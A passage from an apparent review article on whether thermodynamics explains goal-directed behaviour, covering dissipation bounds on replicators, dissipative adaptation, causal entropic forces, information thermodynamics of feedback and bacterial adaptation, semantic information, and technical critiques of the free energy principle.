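Suppose a molecule copies itself once an hour and reverts once in four years. The ratio *g*/*δ* is about 35,000, so if Δ*s* is zero, each copy must release at least 10.5 units of heat. A molecule that lasts a million times longer would have to release nearly 14 units more. *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) recounts England's estimates of this kind for RNA, DNA and a dividing bacterium.

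Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no real replicator can have both of these rates. The simplest copying reaction turns one replicator X and some food into two X. Its reverse needs two X to meet, so it does not happen to each X independently at a fixed rate *δ*. A single X can decay into waste at a fixed rate, but that is a different reaction. Adding an enzyme that breaks X down would make *δ* a thousand times larger without changing the heat released by copying. If the bound applied to this kind of decay, the enzyme would lower the minimum heat of copying by 6.9 units, although it plays no part in copying.

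The exact reverse of a bacterium dividing is two cells merging back into one and giving up the food they used. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) also objects that nobody can yet estimate the probability of such a "de-birth", and that the probability of death is no substitute. It adds that a living organism gives off heat whether or not it reproduces.

Even where the bound holds, it gives only the minimum heat that copying must release. Matter can release a great deal of heat without copying anything, just as a car must burn fuel to climb a hill but can burn the same fuel standing still.

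### Dissipative adaptation

England's later hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, is about what driven matter tends to become. It applies to a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, while an outside drive such as light or a shaking force does work on it. Suppose the system starts in state *i* and could end up in either *j* or *k* after a given time. The ratio of the two probabilities is

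ln[*p*(*j*)/*p*(*k*)] = −*β*(*E*ⱼ − *E*ₖ) + ln[*p*∗(*j*)/*p*∗(*k*)] + *Φ*ⱼ − *Φ*ₖ

The first term favours the state with lower energy *E*, as at equilibrium. In the second term, *p*∗ is the probability of returning to *i* from each state if the drive runs in reverse, which reflects how easy the barriers between the states are to cross. The last two terms depend on the work *W* that the system absorbs on the way to each state, with *Φ* = −ln⟨e^(−*βW*)⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over all the paths to that state.

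*Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) notes that the work terms can dominate, and that they favour transitions that absorb work reliably. Suppose every path to *j* absorbs 5 units of work, while half the paths to *k* absorb 10 units and half absorb none. Both averages are 5 units, but *Φ* is 5 for *j* and only about 0.7 for *k*. If everything else were equal, *j* would be about 74 times as likely as *k*.

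But everything else is rarely equal, because the terms are not independent. If *i* and *j* have the same energy, then *p*(*j*) = *p*∗(*j*)e^*Φ*ⱼ. A probability cannot exceed one, so when *Φ*ⱼ is 5, *p*∗(*j*) can be at most 0.0067. Absorbing and releasing a lot of energy makes a transition hard to reverse, and the second term can cancel whatever the work terms contribute. The formula is exact, but the work alone is not enough to predict the outcome. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) claims only that a finely tuned outcome is possible if the extra dissipation is reliably high enough.

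The meaning of "adapted" also matters. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) uses the word for the most likely and most lasting states, and extends the idea to an atom-like system with two lower energy levels and one upper level. In a familiar example of such a system, a beam of light can excite an atom from only one of its two lower levels. Each time the atom absorbs light, it may fall back into the other lower level, where the light no longer affects it, so it eventually gets stuck there. The atom reaches this state by absorbing work and releasing energy, as the hypothesis requires, but it is no better at doing anything.

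In biology, an adaptation is a trait that helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. Absorbing more energy doesn't necessarily do that. Fresh asphalt absorbs more of the energy in sunlight than a leaf does, and a bacterial spore survives for years by using almost no energy. Dissipative adaptation could still help explain how unusual chemical structures arose before natural selection and why they match the drive, though it would not explain why they benefit from it.

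### Low rattling

An experiment with robots provided a more usable prediction. In *Low rattling* (2021), Pavel Chvykov, Thomas Berrueta, England and colleagues studied small robots, each with two arms that flapped in a programmed pattern. A robot could hardly move by itself, but when several of them were inside a ring they pushed one another around. Chvykov and colleagues predicted that the group would spend most of its time in arrangements with low rattling, meaning those in which the arms' movements cause little random motion. Their formula is

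*p* ∝ e^(−*γR*)

where *p* is the probability of an arrangement, *R* is its rattling and *γ* is a constant close to one. *R* is half the logarithm of the determinant of the velocities' covariance matrix, which measures how widely the velocities vary. If the spread of velocities in one arrangement is half as large in each of three independent directions, *R* is lower by ln 8, and with *γ* = 1 that arrangement is eight times as likely.

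The robots did settle into a few orderly, repeating "dances", although far more disordered arrangements were available. Changing the arms' pattern changed the dances, and making the arms move at random destroyed the order. The dances arise because a group stays longer in arrangements where its random motion is weaker, much as dust collects in the corners of a room.

This is good evidence that driven matter can come to match its drive, and unlike the formula for dissipative adaptation, it uses a number that experimenters can measure beforehand. But no separate part of the group detects and corrects departures from the dance, so this is relaxation, as in a pendulum, rather than regulation. The robots would also settle into a dance that damaged their motors if it rattled little.

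### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer tried to get from entropy to behaviour that looks intelligent. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), they proposed a force that pushes a system towards conditions from which many different futures are possible:

*F* = *T*꜀∇*S*꜀

Here *S*꜀ is the entropy of the paths the system could take from its present state up to a chosen time horizon, and ∇*S*꜀ is the direction in which that entropy increases fastest. *T*꜀ is a constant that sets the strength of the force, not a real temperature.

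For example, a walker in a corridor of five cells moves one cell left or right at random at each step, except at either end, where it can only move inwards. Over two steps, the entropy of its possible paths is 0.69 nats from an end cell, 1.04 nats from the cell next to it and 1.39 nats from the middle. The force therefore pushes the walker towards the middle, where neither wall restricts its next two steps.

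In one of Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it balanced. An upright pole can quickly reach many other positions, whereas a hanging one needs several swings first. In another simulation, a disc was too large to enter a tube that held a smaller disc. It knocked a third disc into the tube and freed the one inside, which it could then push around. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared this to an animal using a tool. They had not programmed either system with the goal of balancing a pole or emptying a tube.

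The difficulty is that this force, unlike an ordinary entropic force, depends on the future. A stretched rubber band pulls back because heat moves its molecules through their possible arrangements, and far more of those are coiled than straight. Nothing in a real cart goes through the pole's possible futures before the cart moves. In the simulation, the computer calculated those futures from a model of the cart and then applied the force. A real cart would need a controller with a similar model, a sensor and a motor. The simulations therefore show what such a controller could do, but they don't show that thermodynamics would produce one.

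The force also depends on the choice of horizon. With a horizon of one step, no force would act on the walker except at or next to the two ends. Many goals also close off options instead of keeping them open. For example, a Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies, which does not maximise its own future paths.

### The boundary these agents need

More recent work on maximum occupancy makes a similar proposal for artificial agents. An agent's only reward is the variety of its future actions and of the states they lead to. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) examines why such agents nevertheless seem to pursue goals like staying alive.

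The agent avoids death because the experiments treat death as a state that the agent can never leave and in which nothing varies, so entropy is zero from then on. Suppose a living agent can always choose between three equally likely actions, and each future step counts for 90% as much as the one before. If only the variety of actions counts, staying alive has a value of ln 3/(1 − 0.9), or about 11 nats, and death has a value of zero.

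When a real organism dies, as Kiefer points out, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and entropy rises. A dead mouse's atoms can spread through the soil, the air and whatever eats it, so they have vastly more possible arrangements than a living mouse's. An agent that maximised entropy should therefore favour death. The modelled agent avoids death only because its designers have already divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states, and count only the variety available to that agent.

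Kiefer's argument is about maximum-occupancy agents, but it seems to apply to the cart as well. The pole stays upright because Wissner-Gross and Freer counted only the paths of the cart and the pole. If they had counted the paths of all the atoms, burning the pole would have made many more futures possible than balancing it. Kiefer also notes that a system able to predict the entropy of its future states must itself be out of equilibrium, which further limits its entropy. He still regards entropy maximisation as central to intelligence, provided that the agent's boundary is one of the constraints. But then entropy maximisation cannot explain where the boundary came from.

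### From faster dissipation to goals

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, offers a more direct route from dissipation to goals. He defines a system's intelligence as the work it causes in its environment divided by the information it irreversibly processes:

*χ* = *W*/*I*

He then conjectures that intelligent systems exist because, far from equilibrium, structures that use up a gradient faster tend to prevail over others. (A gradient is any difference, such as one in temperature or concentration, that can drive a flow.) In his account, turbulence is enough when nothing blocks the gradient, but when the gradient is hard to reach, using it up faster requires prediction and control, so goal-directed systems emerge. He compares this to convection cells forming in a heated fluid and calls the result "inevitable".

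The first step restates the claim of maximum entropy production and has the same problems. Convection cells are a poor analogy for it, because they halve entropy production when the heater's power is fixed. Ray and Boyd's dense networks also settle close to minimum entropy production. Ray and Boyd start from nearly the opposite idea, a possible link between learning and low dissipation, but conclude that spontaneous learning is not a universal law.

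Even if prediction and control would use up a gradient faster, that is no reason to expect them to appear. A coal seam can lie unburned for 300 million years beneath an atmosphere full of oxygen. People eventually dug up some of the coal, but they did not evolve in order to burn it. To support the conjecture, Fagan would have to show a path from simple matter to a controller in which each stage already dissipates faster than the one before. Froese and colleagues make a similar point against Swenson, who holds that living things give up fast dissipation now to reach distant sources of energy later. A later gain cannot explain an earlier step, because nothing in the laws of thermodynamics makes present behaviour depend on future dissipation.

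Living things often slow dissipation, as a bear does when it hibernates. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who studies the origins of life and mind, observes that dissipative structures left to themselves use up the conditions they depend on.

The final step, from control to goals, assumes what it is meant to explain. Fagan's basic measure counts all the work a system causes, whatever it is for. A burning match gives off about 1,000 joules. If it ignites a hectare of forest containing ten tonnes of dry wood, the fire releases about 180 million joules for every joule from the match. By that measure, the match would be far more intelligent than any forester, unless Fagan's rules for choosing a system's boundary exclude it. To separate useful work from mere disruption, he adds a second measure that counts only work towards a goal, which he describes as externally specified. The theory can therefore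 be used to measure how efficiently a system pursues a goal that someone has chosen, but it does not derive the goal from the dissipation.

### Whether goals raise entropy production

Froese and colleagues propose a "participation criterion", under which measurement must in principle be able to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that is not. They think Swenson's law fails this criterion because it gives every dissipative structure the same end, whether the structure is a convection cell or a person.

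Froese and colleagues propose irruption theory, which assumes that an agent's motivations make a difference to its body, that nobody can measure how they do so, and that the body's physical state does not fully determine what the agent does. If these assumptions hold, the agent's motivations should show up as changes that nobody could predict from its physiology alone. Froese and colleagues call these changes irruptions and predict that they speed up entropy production.

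This would be a remarkable discovery, since it would give end-directedness a thermodynamic signature. However, the same paper suggests that irruptions could slow dissipation, for example by making a cell's use of energy less efficient, and that this may have been their main role in the earliest life. Unless the theory predicts when each effect should occur, either result would fit it. Extra randomness would also be weak evidence of a motive, because unmeasured events in the body look random too.

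Froese and colleagues describe the thermodynamic part of the theory as speculative and report no test of it. They say it agrees with findings that link fluctuations in the brain to behaviour and thought, but those findings are equally compatible with the ordinary view that thinking is a physical process that uses energy. A real test would have to compare two cases that require the same muscular and neural work but differ in whether the behaviour has a goal. This seems hard to arrange, since a person's brain activity also changes when they stop pursuing a goal.

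## What does pursuing a goal cost in energy and information?

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the entropy a system must pass to its surroundings to reach a goal, though it does not seem to give matter any goals. A system that ends up in the same few states from many starting points loses entropy, and by the second law its surroundings must gain at least as much.

### The heat of convergence

Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of *N* states, and some process brings it into one of *M* states, again equally likely. Its entropy falls by *k* ln(*N*/*M*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the surroundings have a fixed temperature *T*, they take up this entropy as heat, so the process must release

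*Q* ≥ *kT* ln(*N*/*M*)

Halving the number of equally likely states a system can be in lowers its entropy by one bit and, at 300 kelvin, releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) gives the same minimum per bit for any process that lowers a system's entropy, even if its states are not equally likely.

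The bound assumes that the surroundings have a single temperature, that the system starts out uncorrelated with them, and that every state covers the same number of arrangements of atoms. A state can cover many arrangements, such as all those in which a cell is in a certain square of a dish.

If a bacterium could be in any of 1,000 patches and ends up in the one with sugar, its position loses about 10 bits of entropy, which requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases nearly three times as much. The cell uses far more than this minimum to reach the sugar because it has to push through water.

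A pendulum must also release heat as it settles. Suppose all we know about a 100-gram pendulum is that it swings no more than one centimetre above its lowest point. By the time it hangs still, apart from thermal jitter, the entropy of its angle and speed has fallen by about 60 bits. This reduction requires releasing at least about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat, but friction releases up to 0.01 joules, more than 10¹⁶ times as much. Every system that converges must therefore dissipate, whether or not it has a purpose. The bound depends only on the states at the start and the end, so it cannot solve the equilibrium problem of telling a pendulum from a regulator.

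### What a measurement is worth

A regulator uses information, and information has thermodynamic value. In 1929 Leo Szilard imagined a box containing a single gas molecule. Someone slides a partition into the middle, observes which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition to the far end. At volume *V* the molecule exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, so it does *kT* ln 2 of work as the volume doubles, drawing heat from the surroundings. The box is then back in its initial state, and heat from a single temperature seems to have turned entirely into work, which the second law forbids.

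The record of which side the molecule was on has changed. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that resetting a memory that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. This is the convergence bound with *N* = 2 and *M* = 1. Charles Bennett later used Landauer's argument to explain Szilard's engine, which has to clear its memory before the next cycle and uses at least as much work doing so as it gained.

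In 2008 Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda extended the second law to cover feedback of this kind. If a process starts and ends at temperature *T*, the average work it can deliver is

*W* ≤ −Δ*F* + *kTI*

Here Δ*F* is the change in free energy and *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between the system's state and the measurement. Without a measurement, the work cannot exceed the fall in free energy. Each nat of mutual information raises this limit by *kT*.

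If the sensor in Szilard's box is right only three times in four, it supplies 0.13 nats (0.19 bits) of information, so the engine can deliver at most 0.13*kT* of work on average. To reach this limit, the operator stops moving the partition when the side indicated by the sensor fills three quarters of the box. When the reading is right, the molecule's volume grows by half and it does 0.41*kT* of work. When the reading is wrong, the partition squeezes the molecule into half its previous volume, which takes 0.69*kT* of work, so the net output averages 0.13*kT*.

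In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe, Sagawa, Ueda and colleagues tested the idea on a pair of joined plastic beads, each about 0.3 micrometres across, that could rotate on a glass surface. An electric field gave the beads a series of energy steps to climb, like a spiral staircase. Collisions with water molecules occasionally knocked them up a step. When a camera detected this, a computer switched the field to put a barrier behind them. The beads' free energy rose by more than the work the field did on them, and the excess was about 28% of *kTI*, the maximum the measurements allowed. The camera and computer used far more energy than the beads gained, so the system as a whole did not violate the second law of thermodynamics.

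Extracting more work than the ordinary second law allows at a single temperature is therefore a physical sign of feedback. No pendulum does this, but neither do most regulators. The thermostat in the heated room had to gather at least 0.9 nats of information an hour. Erasing that much takes less than 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is far too little to detect by measuring the power of a heater that gives out about 6.5 million joules in the same hour.

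### The price of adaptation in bacteria

The thermodynamics of information matters more in a cell, where the machinery is molecular. For example, *E. coli* adapts to a change by methylation, which returns it to its usual rate of tumbling so that it can respond to the next change. Methyl groups make a receptor more active, so high activity must lead to the loss of methyl groups for the receptor to return to normal.

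At chemical equilibrium, methylation cannot make receptors more active while activity reduces methylation. The probability of each receptor state depends only on its free energy, so if methylated receptors tend to be active, active receptors must tend to be methylated. Activity would then increase methylation, and the feedback would amplify a disturbance. *E. coli* avoids this by using fuel. One enzyme adds methyl groups mainly to inactive receptors, another removes them mainly from active ones, and the methyl groups come from an energy-rich molecule that the cell has to keep making.

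This comes closer than the heat bound to distinguishing regulation from relaxation. A chemical system can relax into a state without fuel, but it needs a continuous supply of free energy to hold an activity steady by this kind of feedback. Needing such a supply does not show that a system is regulating, however, because a hurricane needs one too.

In *The energy-speed-accuracy trade-off in sensory adaptation* (2012), Lan, Sartori and colleagues worked out how much energy such a circuit needs:

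*P* ≈ *cσ*²*ω* ln(*ε*₀/*ε*)

*P* is the power the circuit dissipates, *ω* is the rate at which it adapts, and *ε* is the error that remains after it adapts. The random variation in activity is *σ*², and *c* and *ε*₀ are constants for a given circuit. At a given accuracy, adapting twice as fast takes twice the power. Power rises more slowly with accuracy, because it depends on the logarithm of the error. If *ε*₀ were 1, reducing the error from 10% to 1% would double the power, and reducing it again to 0.1% would increase the power by a further 50%. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) points out that the derivation assumes activity changes much faster than methylation.

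Lan and colleagues tested the relation by keeping *E. coli* in a medium with few nutrients and following its responses with fluorescent reporters. As the cells lost energy, they adapted more and more slowly, but just as accurately as before. This fits the relation, but the test is fairly weak. The researchers didn't measure the power that adaptation used, and a shortage of the molecule that supplies methyl groups would slow adaptation under almost any theory.

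Most later work has been theoretical. In simulations from *Nonequilibrium Enhances Adaptation Efficiency of Stochastic Biochemical Systems*, circuits driven further from equilibrium likewise responded more sensitively and recovered more accurately. Energy can also reduce noise, as Sartori and Tu explain in *The free energy cost of reducing noise while maintaining a high sensitivity*. At equilibrium, a system that responds strongly to signals must also fluctuate strongly by itself, but a system that consumes free energy can respond strongly while fluctuating little. The 2012 relation describes speed by a single time constant, so it cannot show how efficient a cell is at each moment while it adapts, as *Stochastic thermodynamic limit on E. coli adaptation by Information geometric approach* (2018) points out. In that paper's simulations, adaptation was most efficient at a certain level of noise,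 which suggests that less noise is not always better.

Sartori, Granger and colleagues (2014) connected this energy use to Landauer's principle. When a receptor adapts to a new concentration, its methyl groups lose their record of the old concentration and store a record of the new one. They showed that the entropy this produces exceeds the amount of old information erased, and that the amount of new information sets a minimum for the energy used. For a concentration that switches between two values, they calculated that *E. coli*'s receptors use energy in the range of this minimum. The thermostat's heater, by contrast, uses more than 10²⁷ times its minimum. The *E. coli* calculation covers only the receptors and leaves out the energy the cell uses to swim.

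In 2021 Henry Mattingly and colleagues measured how much information *E. coli*'s signalling pathway acquires as the cells climb a gradient towards food, and how fast they climb. The cells use much less than the one bit needed to tell up from down to control when they tumble. Yet they climb at more than half the maximum speed possible at the rate they acquire information, even though some of that information is irrelevant to the gradient's direction.

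### Information that matters to survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a way to separate the information a system needs from the rest. They choose a viability function, which measures how well the system is maintaining its existence. They then scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, let both run for a chosen time, and see how far viability falls. They call the information that affects viability semantic information. For example, if a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only the bit specifying which side the food is on affects its survival, then only that bit is semantic.

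Swapping rocks between fields doesn't change how many of them crumble within a year, so a rock's correlations with its field have almost no value to it. Similarly, moving hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean makes little difference to how many survive the next hour. But birds that remember where they hid food would starve more often if someone moved them to a different forest. This gives Kolchinsky and Wolpert a physical reason to group hurricanes with rocks rather than birds, even though hurricanes, like birds, need a flow of energy.

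To find out which bits matter, they scramble only some of the information. In their model, food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and moves towards it, and can eat anything at its own place or the next one. It holds log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the food is at places 2, 3 or 4, however, the agent can eat at once, so it loses nothing if someone scrambles the differences between these three. It still has to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the semantic information is

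2 × 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) = 1.37 bits

About 60% of the agent's information therefore matters to its survival. Scrambling all of the information causes some agents to walk away from food at the ends and die.

They usually measure viability by the negative of the system's entropy, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a body's atoms could be arranged would make a living body. This lets them compare the benefit of information with the work needed to acquire it in the same units. In the five-place model, scrambling all of the agent's information raises its final entropy by 22.1 bits. The minimum work needed to acquire that information could have directly reduced entropy by only 2.32 bits, so the benefit is about 9.5 times as large. The ratio can be far larger. If a hamburger with a million joules of free energy is in one of two places and there is time to visit only one, the single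 bit that identifies the right place gains the agent 500,000 joules on average, while acquiring it can take as little as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Information can also have a negative value under this measure if it leads to mistakes. For example, a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better if that information were scrambled.

However, the measure concerns survival, and not all goals are about survival. A thermostat needs information about its room to keep the room at 20 °C, but scrambling that information hardly affects how long the thermostat lasts, so almost none of it counts. A torpedo's information about the ship leads to the torpedo's own destruction, so the measure puts a torpedo that works perfectly in the same category as the mutant bacterium.

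One could replace viability with the probability of reaching a target set, such as a room at 20 °C or a sunken ship. The thermostat's and the torpedo's information would then count, but someone would have to specify the target. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach because the information would have meaning for the scientist who assigns the goal, not for the system. They acknowledge that the scientist also chooses the viability function, but argue that one such function can apply to any physical system and that an agent nearly always has to continue existing to achieve anything else. Entropy is a crude measure of viability, since a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy.

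The result also depends on which situations the scientist includes. The hurricane's correlations are of little use because Kolchinsky and Wolpert move it only to other warm water. If the scrambling could put it over land and the test ran for two days, many storms would decay, and the correlation between storms and warm water would appear more useful. They suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the most semantic information, which might identify agents automatically, but they left this to later work.

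*Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) defines what an observation means to an agent in terms of the agent's internal model for predicting its environment, rather than its survival. The thousand useless bits could then have a lot of meaning if they helped with prediction. But the agent in this theory only observes and never acts, so the theory does not yet provide a way to tell which information serves a goal.

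### How much a forager needs to know

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) reports the first detailed test of semantic information on a model of an organism's behaviour. The simulated forager moves at a constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. It eats any food within a distance *r*, turns towards food that comes within a larger distance *R*, and dies when its fuel runs out. The paper defines viability as the forager's expected lifetime.

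The scrambling adds noise to the forager's sense of direction. At a noise level *η*, the forager sets off at a random angle of up to 180° × *η* to either side of the food, so each sighting provides log₂(1/*η*) bits. Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels, starting each forager with half a tank of fuel.

Geometry determines how much noise the forager can tolerate. If the food is at distance *R* and the forager's heading is off by an angle *θ*, it passes within *R* sin *θ* of the food, so it always gets the food if sin *θ* is never more than *r*/*R*. In the simulations *R* was 4*r*, which allows an error of up to 14.5°. This corresponds to *η* = 0.08, or about 3.6 bits per sighting.

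The simulated lifetimes agreed with this threshold. Above 3.6 bits, greater precision shortened the forager's route slightly but hardly changed its lifetime. Below 3.6 bits, the forager began to miss its food and died sooner, and each lost bit shortened its life most near the threshold. The threshold stayed the same at six different speeds and when the forager used a random walk or other search methods until it sensed food.

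However, the value of this information depends on the surroundings. A forager that turns in a random direction each time it sights food still bumps into some by chance. In one of the simulated settings, Sowinski and colleagues' formula gives it a lifetime of 0.83 full tanks, compared with 0.5 if it never ate. If it moves fast enough, or food is plentiful enough, each meal fuels a search long enough to find the next one. The forager can then live practically forever without any sense of direction, so the 3.6 bits that can be vital where food is scarce are worthless to it.

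By Landauer's bound, erasing 3.6 bits takes at least about 10⁻²⁰ joules. The simulation leaves out even this small amount, because the forager uses the same amount of fuel however good its sensor is. Sowinski and colleagues leave the energy needed to acquire information to future work. Their model therefore shows how much information a forager needs, but not whether a better sensor would be worth the energy needed to run it.

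### When actions change what comes next

Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, included both the gains and the costs of information for an agent with a memory. In each round, the agent receives a physical object whose state carries an observation *S*, such as a particle in one of two wells. It changes the object's state, which then carries its action *A*, and updates its memory *M*. The environment takes the object and produces the next observation. In the long run, the average work the agent can extract per round is at most

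*H*(*A*|*M*) − *H*(*S*|*M*)

in units of *kT* ln 2. As in Szilard's box, an object whose state the agent can predict is a source of work, and the agent gets the work out by letting the state become random. Fiderer and colleagues call the highest rate that any agent could achieve the environment's work capacity. It is an ideal limit, for a single temperature and for objects whose possible states all have the same energy.

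If an agent's actions don't affect what it observes next, it can extract more work by predicting its observations. For example, suppose a 1 is always followed by a 0, while a 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. An agent that remembers the last symbol can extract a third of a unit of work per round, compared with 0.08 units for an agent without memory.

This changes when an agent's actions affect what it observes. In another environment, for example, action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that always chooses 0 can predict every observation, but it extracts nothing because its actions are not random. An agent that chooses by coin toss extracts 0.19 units per round. The best agent chooses 0 about 71% of the time and extracts 0.27 units.

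Remembering its action would help this agent predict the next observation, but a remembered action is no longer random from the agent's point of view. *H*(*A*|*M*) is then zero, and the agent extracts no work or even has to supply some. The most efficient agent therefore has to forget some of what it has done. Fiderer and colleagues proved that in this environment, for any finite size of memory, the agents that predict best and the agents that extract the most work are never the same.

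This result is about agents that harvest work, but few goals consist of harvesting work. Fiderer and colleagues leave goal-directed behaviour to future research and suggest two ways to study it. One is to specify a desired behaviour and look for the agent that produces it with the least energy. The other is to present rewards as predictable observations, so that an agent trying to extract work would also seek rewards. In both, a researcher has to choose the goal before calculating how much energy it requires.

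## Does the free energy principle give a physics of goals?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle, which would let researchers study a system without first choosing its goal. Under this principle, an observer can describe any system that keeps a boundary and a steady state as if it inferred the causes of its sensations and acted to keep those sensations as expected. The system's goals are then the conditions it is usually in.

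Friston first applied the free energy principle to the brain and later extended it to anything that lasts. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) attributes "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference" to any thing that reaches a steady state away from equilibrium. A boundary and a steady state are physical properties, so if this is right, physicists could find a system's goals without consulting a designer or a user.

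### Two kinds of free energy

The free energy in the principle's name is variational free energy, a quantity from statistics:

*F* = −ln *p*(*b*) + *D*(*q*‖*p*)

Here *b* is what the system senses, and −ln *p*(*b*) is the surprisal of *b*, which is large for rare sensations. The divergence *D* measures how far the system's belief *q* about the causes of *b* is from the correct probabilities. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so *F* is never smaller than the surprisal.

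Suppose a lizard's skin is cold 10% of the time, so that cold skin has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. Suppose also that when its skin is cold, the probability that a cloud has covered the sun is 3/4, but the lizard's internal state corresponds to a probability of 1/2. The divergence then adds 0.14 nats. The lizard can remove the 0.14 by correcting its belief, but to reduce the 2.30 it has to warm its skin, for instance by moving to a sunny rock, which brings the surprisal down to 0.11. Friston calls this combination of inference and action "active inference."

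Thermodynamic free energy, *U* − *TS*, is measured in joules. Variational free energy has a similar form, an average "energy" minus an entropy, but its "energy" is the negative logarithm of a probability, and there is no temperature. The two can change in opposite directions. When a lizard dies and decays, its thermodynamic free energy falls, but its variational free energy rises because its condition becomes very improbable for a lizard.

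### From random motion to beliefs

The argument starts with a system whose state *z* changes partly at random:

d*z*/d*t* = *f*(*z*) + *ω*

The function *f* gives the average motion from each state, and *ω* is noise. Friston assumes that the system settles into a steady-state density *p*(*z*), which gives the proportion of time it spends in each state in the long run. One can then rewrite *f* as

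*f*(*z*) = (*Γ* − *Q*)∇ln *p*(*z*)

The term with *Γ*, the strength of the noise, moves the system towards more probable states and offsets the spreading that noise causes. The term with *Q* produces solenoidal flow, which circulates the system among equally probable states.

Next, Friston divides the variables into external states *y*, sensory states *s*, active states *a* and internal states *x*. External states do not act directly on active or internal ones, and internal states do not act directly on sensory or external ones. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket if, once they are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones:

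*p*(*y*, *x*|*s*, *a*) = *p*(*y*|*s*, *a*) *p*(*x*|*s*, *a*)

In a bacterium, for example, Friston and colleagues take the cell surface as sensory and the filaments beneath it as active.

Each blanket state has a corresponding most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If the most likely internal state determines that distribution, an observer can treat that internal state as encoding a belief about the outside. Since the average flow leads towards more probable states, the observer can also describe the system as reducing its surprisal.

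Goals enter the theory at this last step. Friston and colleagues refer to goal states "encoded by the steady-state density", so a preferred state is a probable one. Kiefer explains that the preferred outcomes in such models represent the states a system must stay in to persist.

This makes it hard for a system to fail to reach its goal. The faulty thermostat would again have 25 °C as its goal. A Pacific salmon spends a tiny part of its life spawning, so spawning would hardly count as a goal. Over a long enough period, a mouse is dead for far longer than it is alive, so someone has to restrict the density to the mouse's lifetime to make staying alive its goal.

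### A string of beads

A simple linear system shows what the argument requires. Four small beads sit in a line under water, connected to each other and to a post at each end by five identical springs. Collisions with water molecules make the beads jitter. The beads' displacements from their resting positions are, from left to right, the external, sensory, active and internal variables.

The middle two beads form an exact Markov blanket. The external bead is coupled only to its post and the sensory bead, so its most likely displacement is *s*/2. The internal bead's most likely displacement is *a*/2. Once *s* and *a* are known, neither end bead provides any information about the other.

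But the internal bead does not encode a belief about the external one. If *s* is 2 micrometres and *a* is 1, the external bead is most likely to be at 1 and the internal bead at 0.5. If *s* changes to −2, the external bead's most likely position becomes −1, but the internal bead's stays at 0.5. The same internal state can therefore occur with two different distributions over external states.

Removing one bead solves this problem. If a single middle bead at *b* is the whole blanket, both end beads are most likely at *b*/2. An observer can then interpret the internal bead's average position as a belief about where the external bead is. However, the string is a passive system that relaxes to equilibrium, like a pendulum. If having beliefs in this sense were enough for having goals, the principle would face the equilibrium problem that Nagel and Bedau discussed.

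### How many systems qualify

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that a system can lack a Markov blanket even if its inside and outside never interact directly. Their counterexample has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The sensory and active variables influence each other and both of the other variables. The external variable influences only the sensory one, and the internal variable influences only the active one. The internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the present values of the sensory and active variables are known, because both were influenced by earlier sensory and active values that can't be worked out from the present ones.

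Biehl and colleagues also found a gap in Friston's 2013 argument from the flow of a system's states to inference. Friston claimed that the belief encoded by the internal states must equal the correct probabilities, because the divergence between them has zero slope. But a slope that is zero everywhere only means that the divergence is constant, and Biehl and colleagues gave an example in which it can be arbitrarily large.

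Newer versions use the most likely internal state instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues point out that the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why the internal states should be said to hold the belief. In the three-bead string, someone who knows where the middle bead is learns nothing more about the external bead by looking at the internal one.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold in linear systems whose variables influence one another weakly. A Markov blanket is a good approximation when the influences are very weak, but it usually breaks down when they are stronger. The version they examined also requires no solenoidal flow between the four groups of variables. Under their assumptions, this means that any two groups must influence each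 other equally strongly. A bacterium does not meet this requirement, because sugar strongly affects its receptors while the receptors hardly affect the sugar.

If there is only one variable of each kind, the requirement rules out circulation, so the system must be at equilibrium. The simplest systems that satisfy these conditions exactly are therefore ones like the string of beads.

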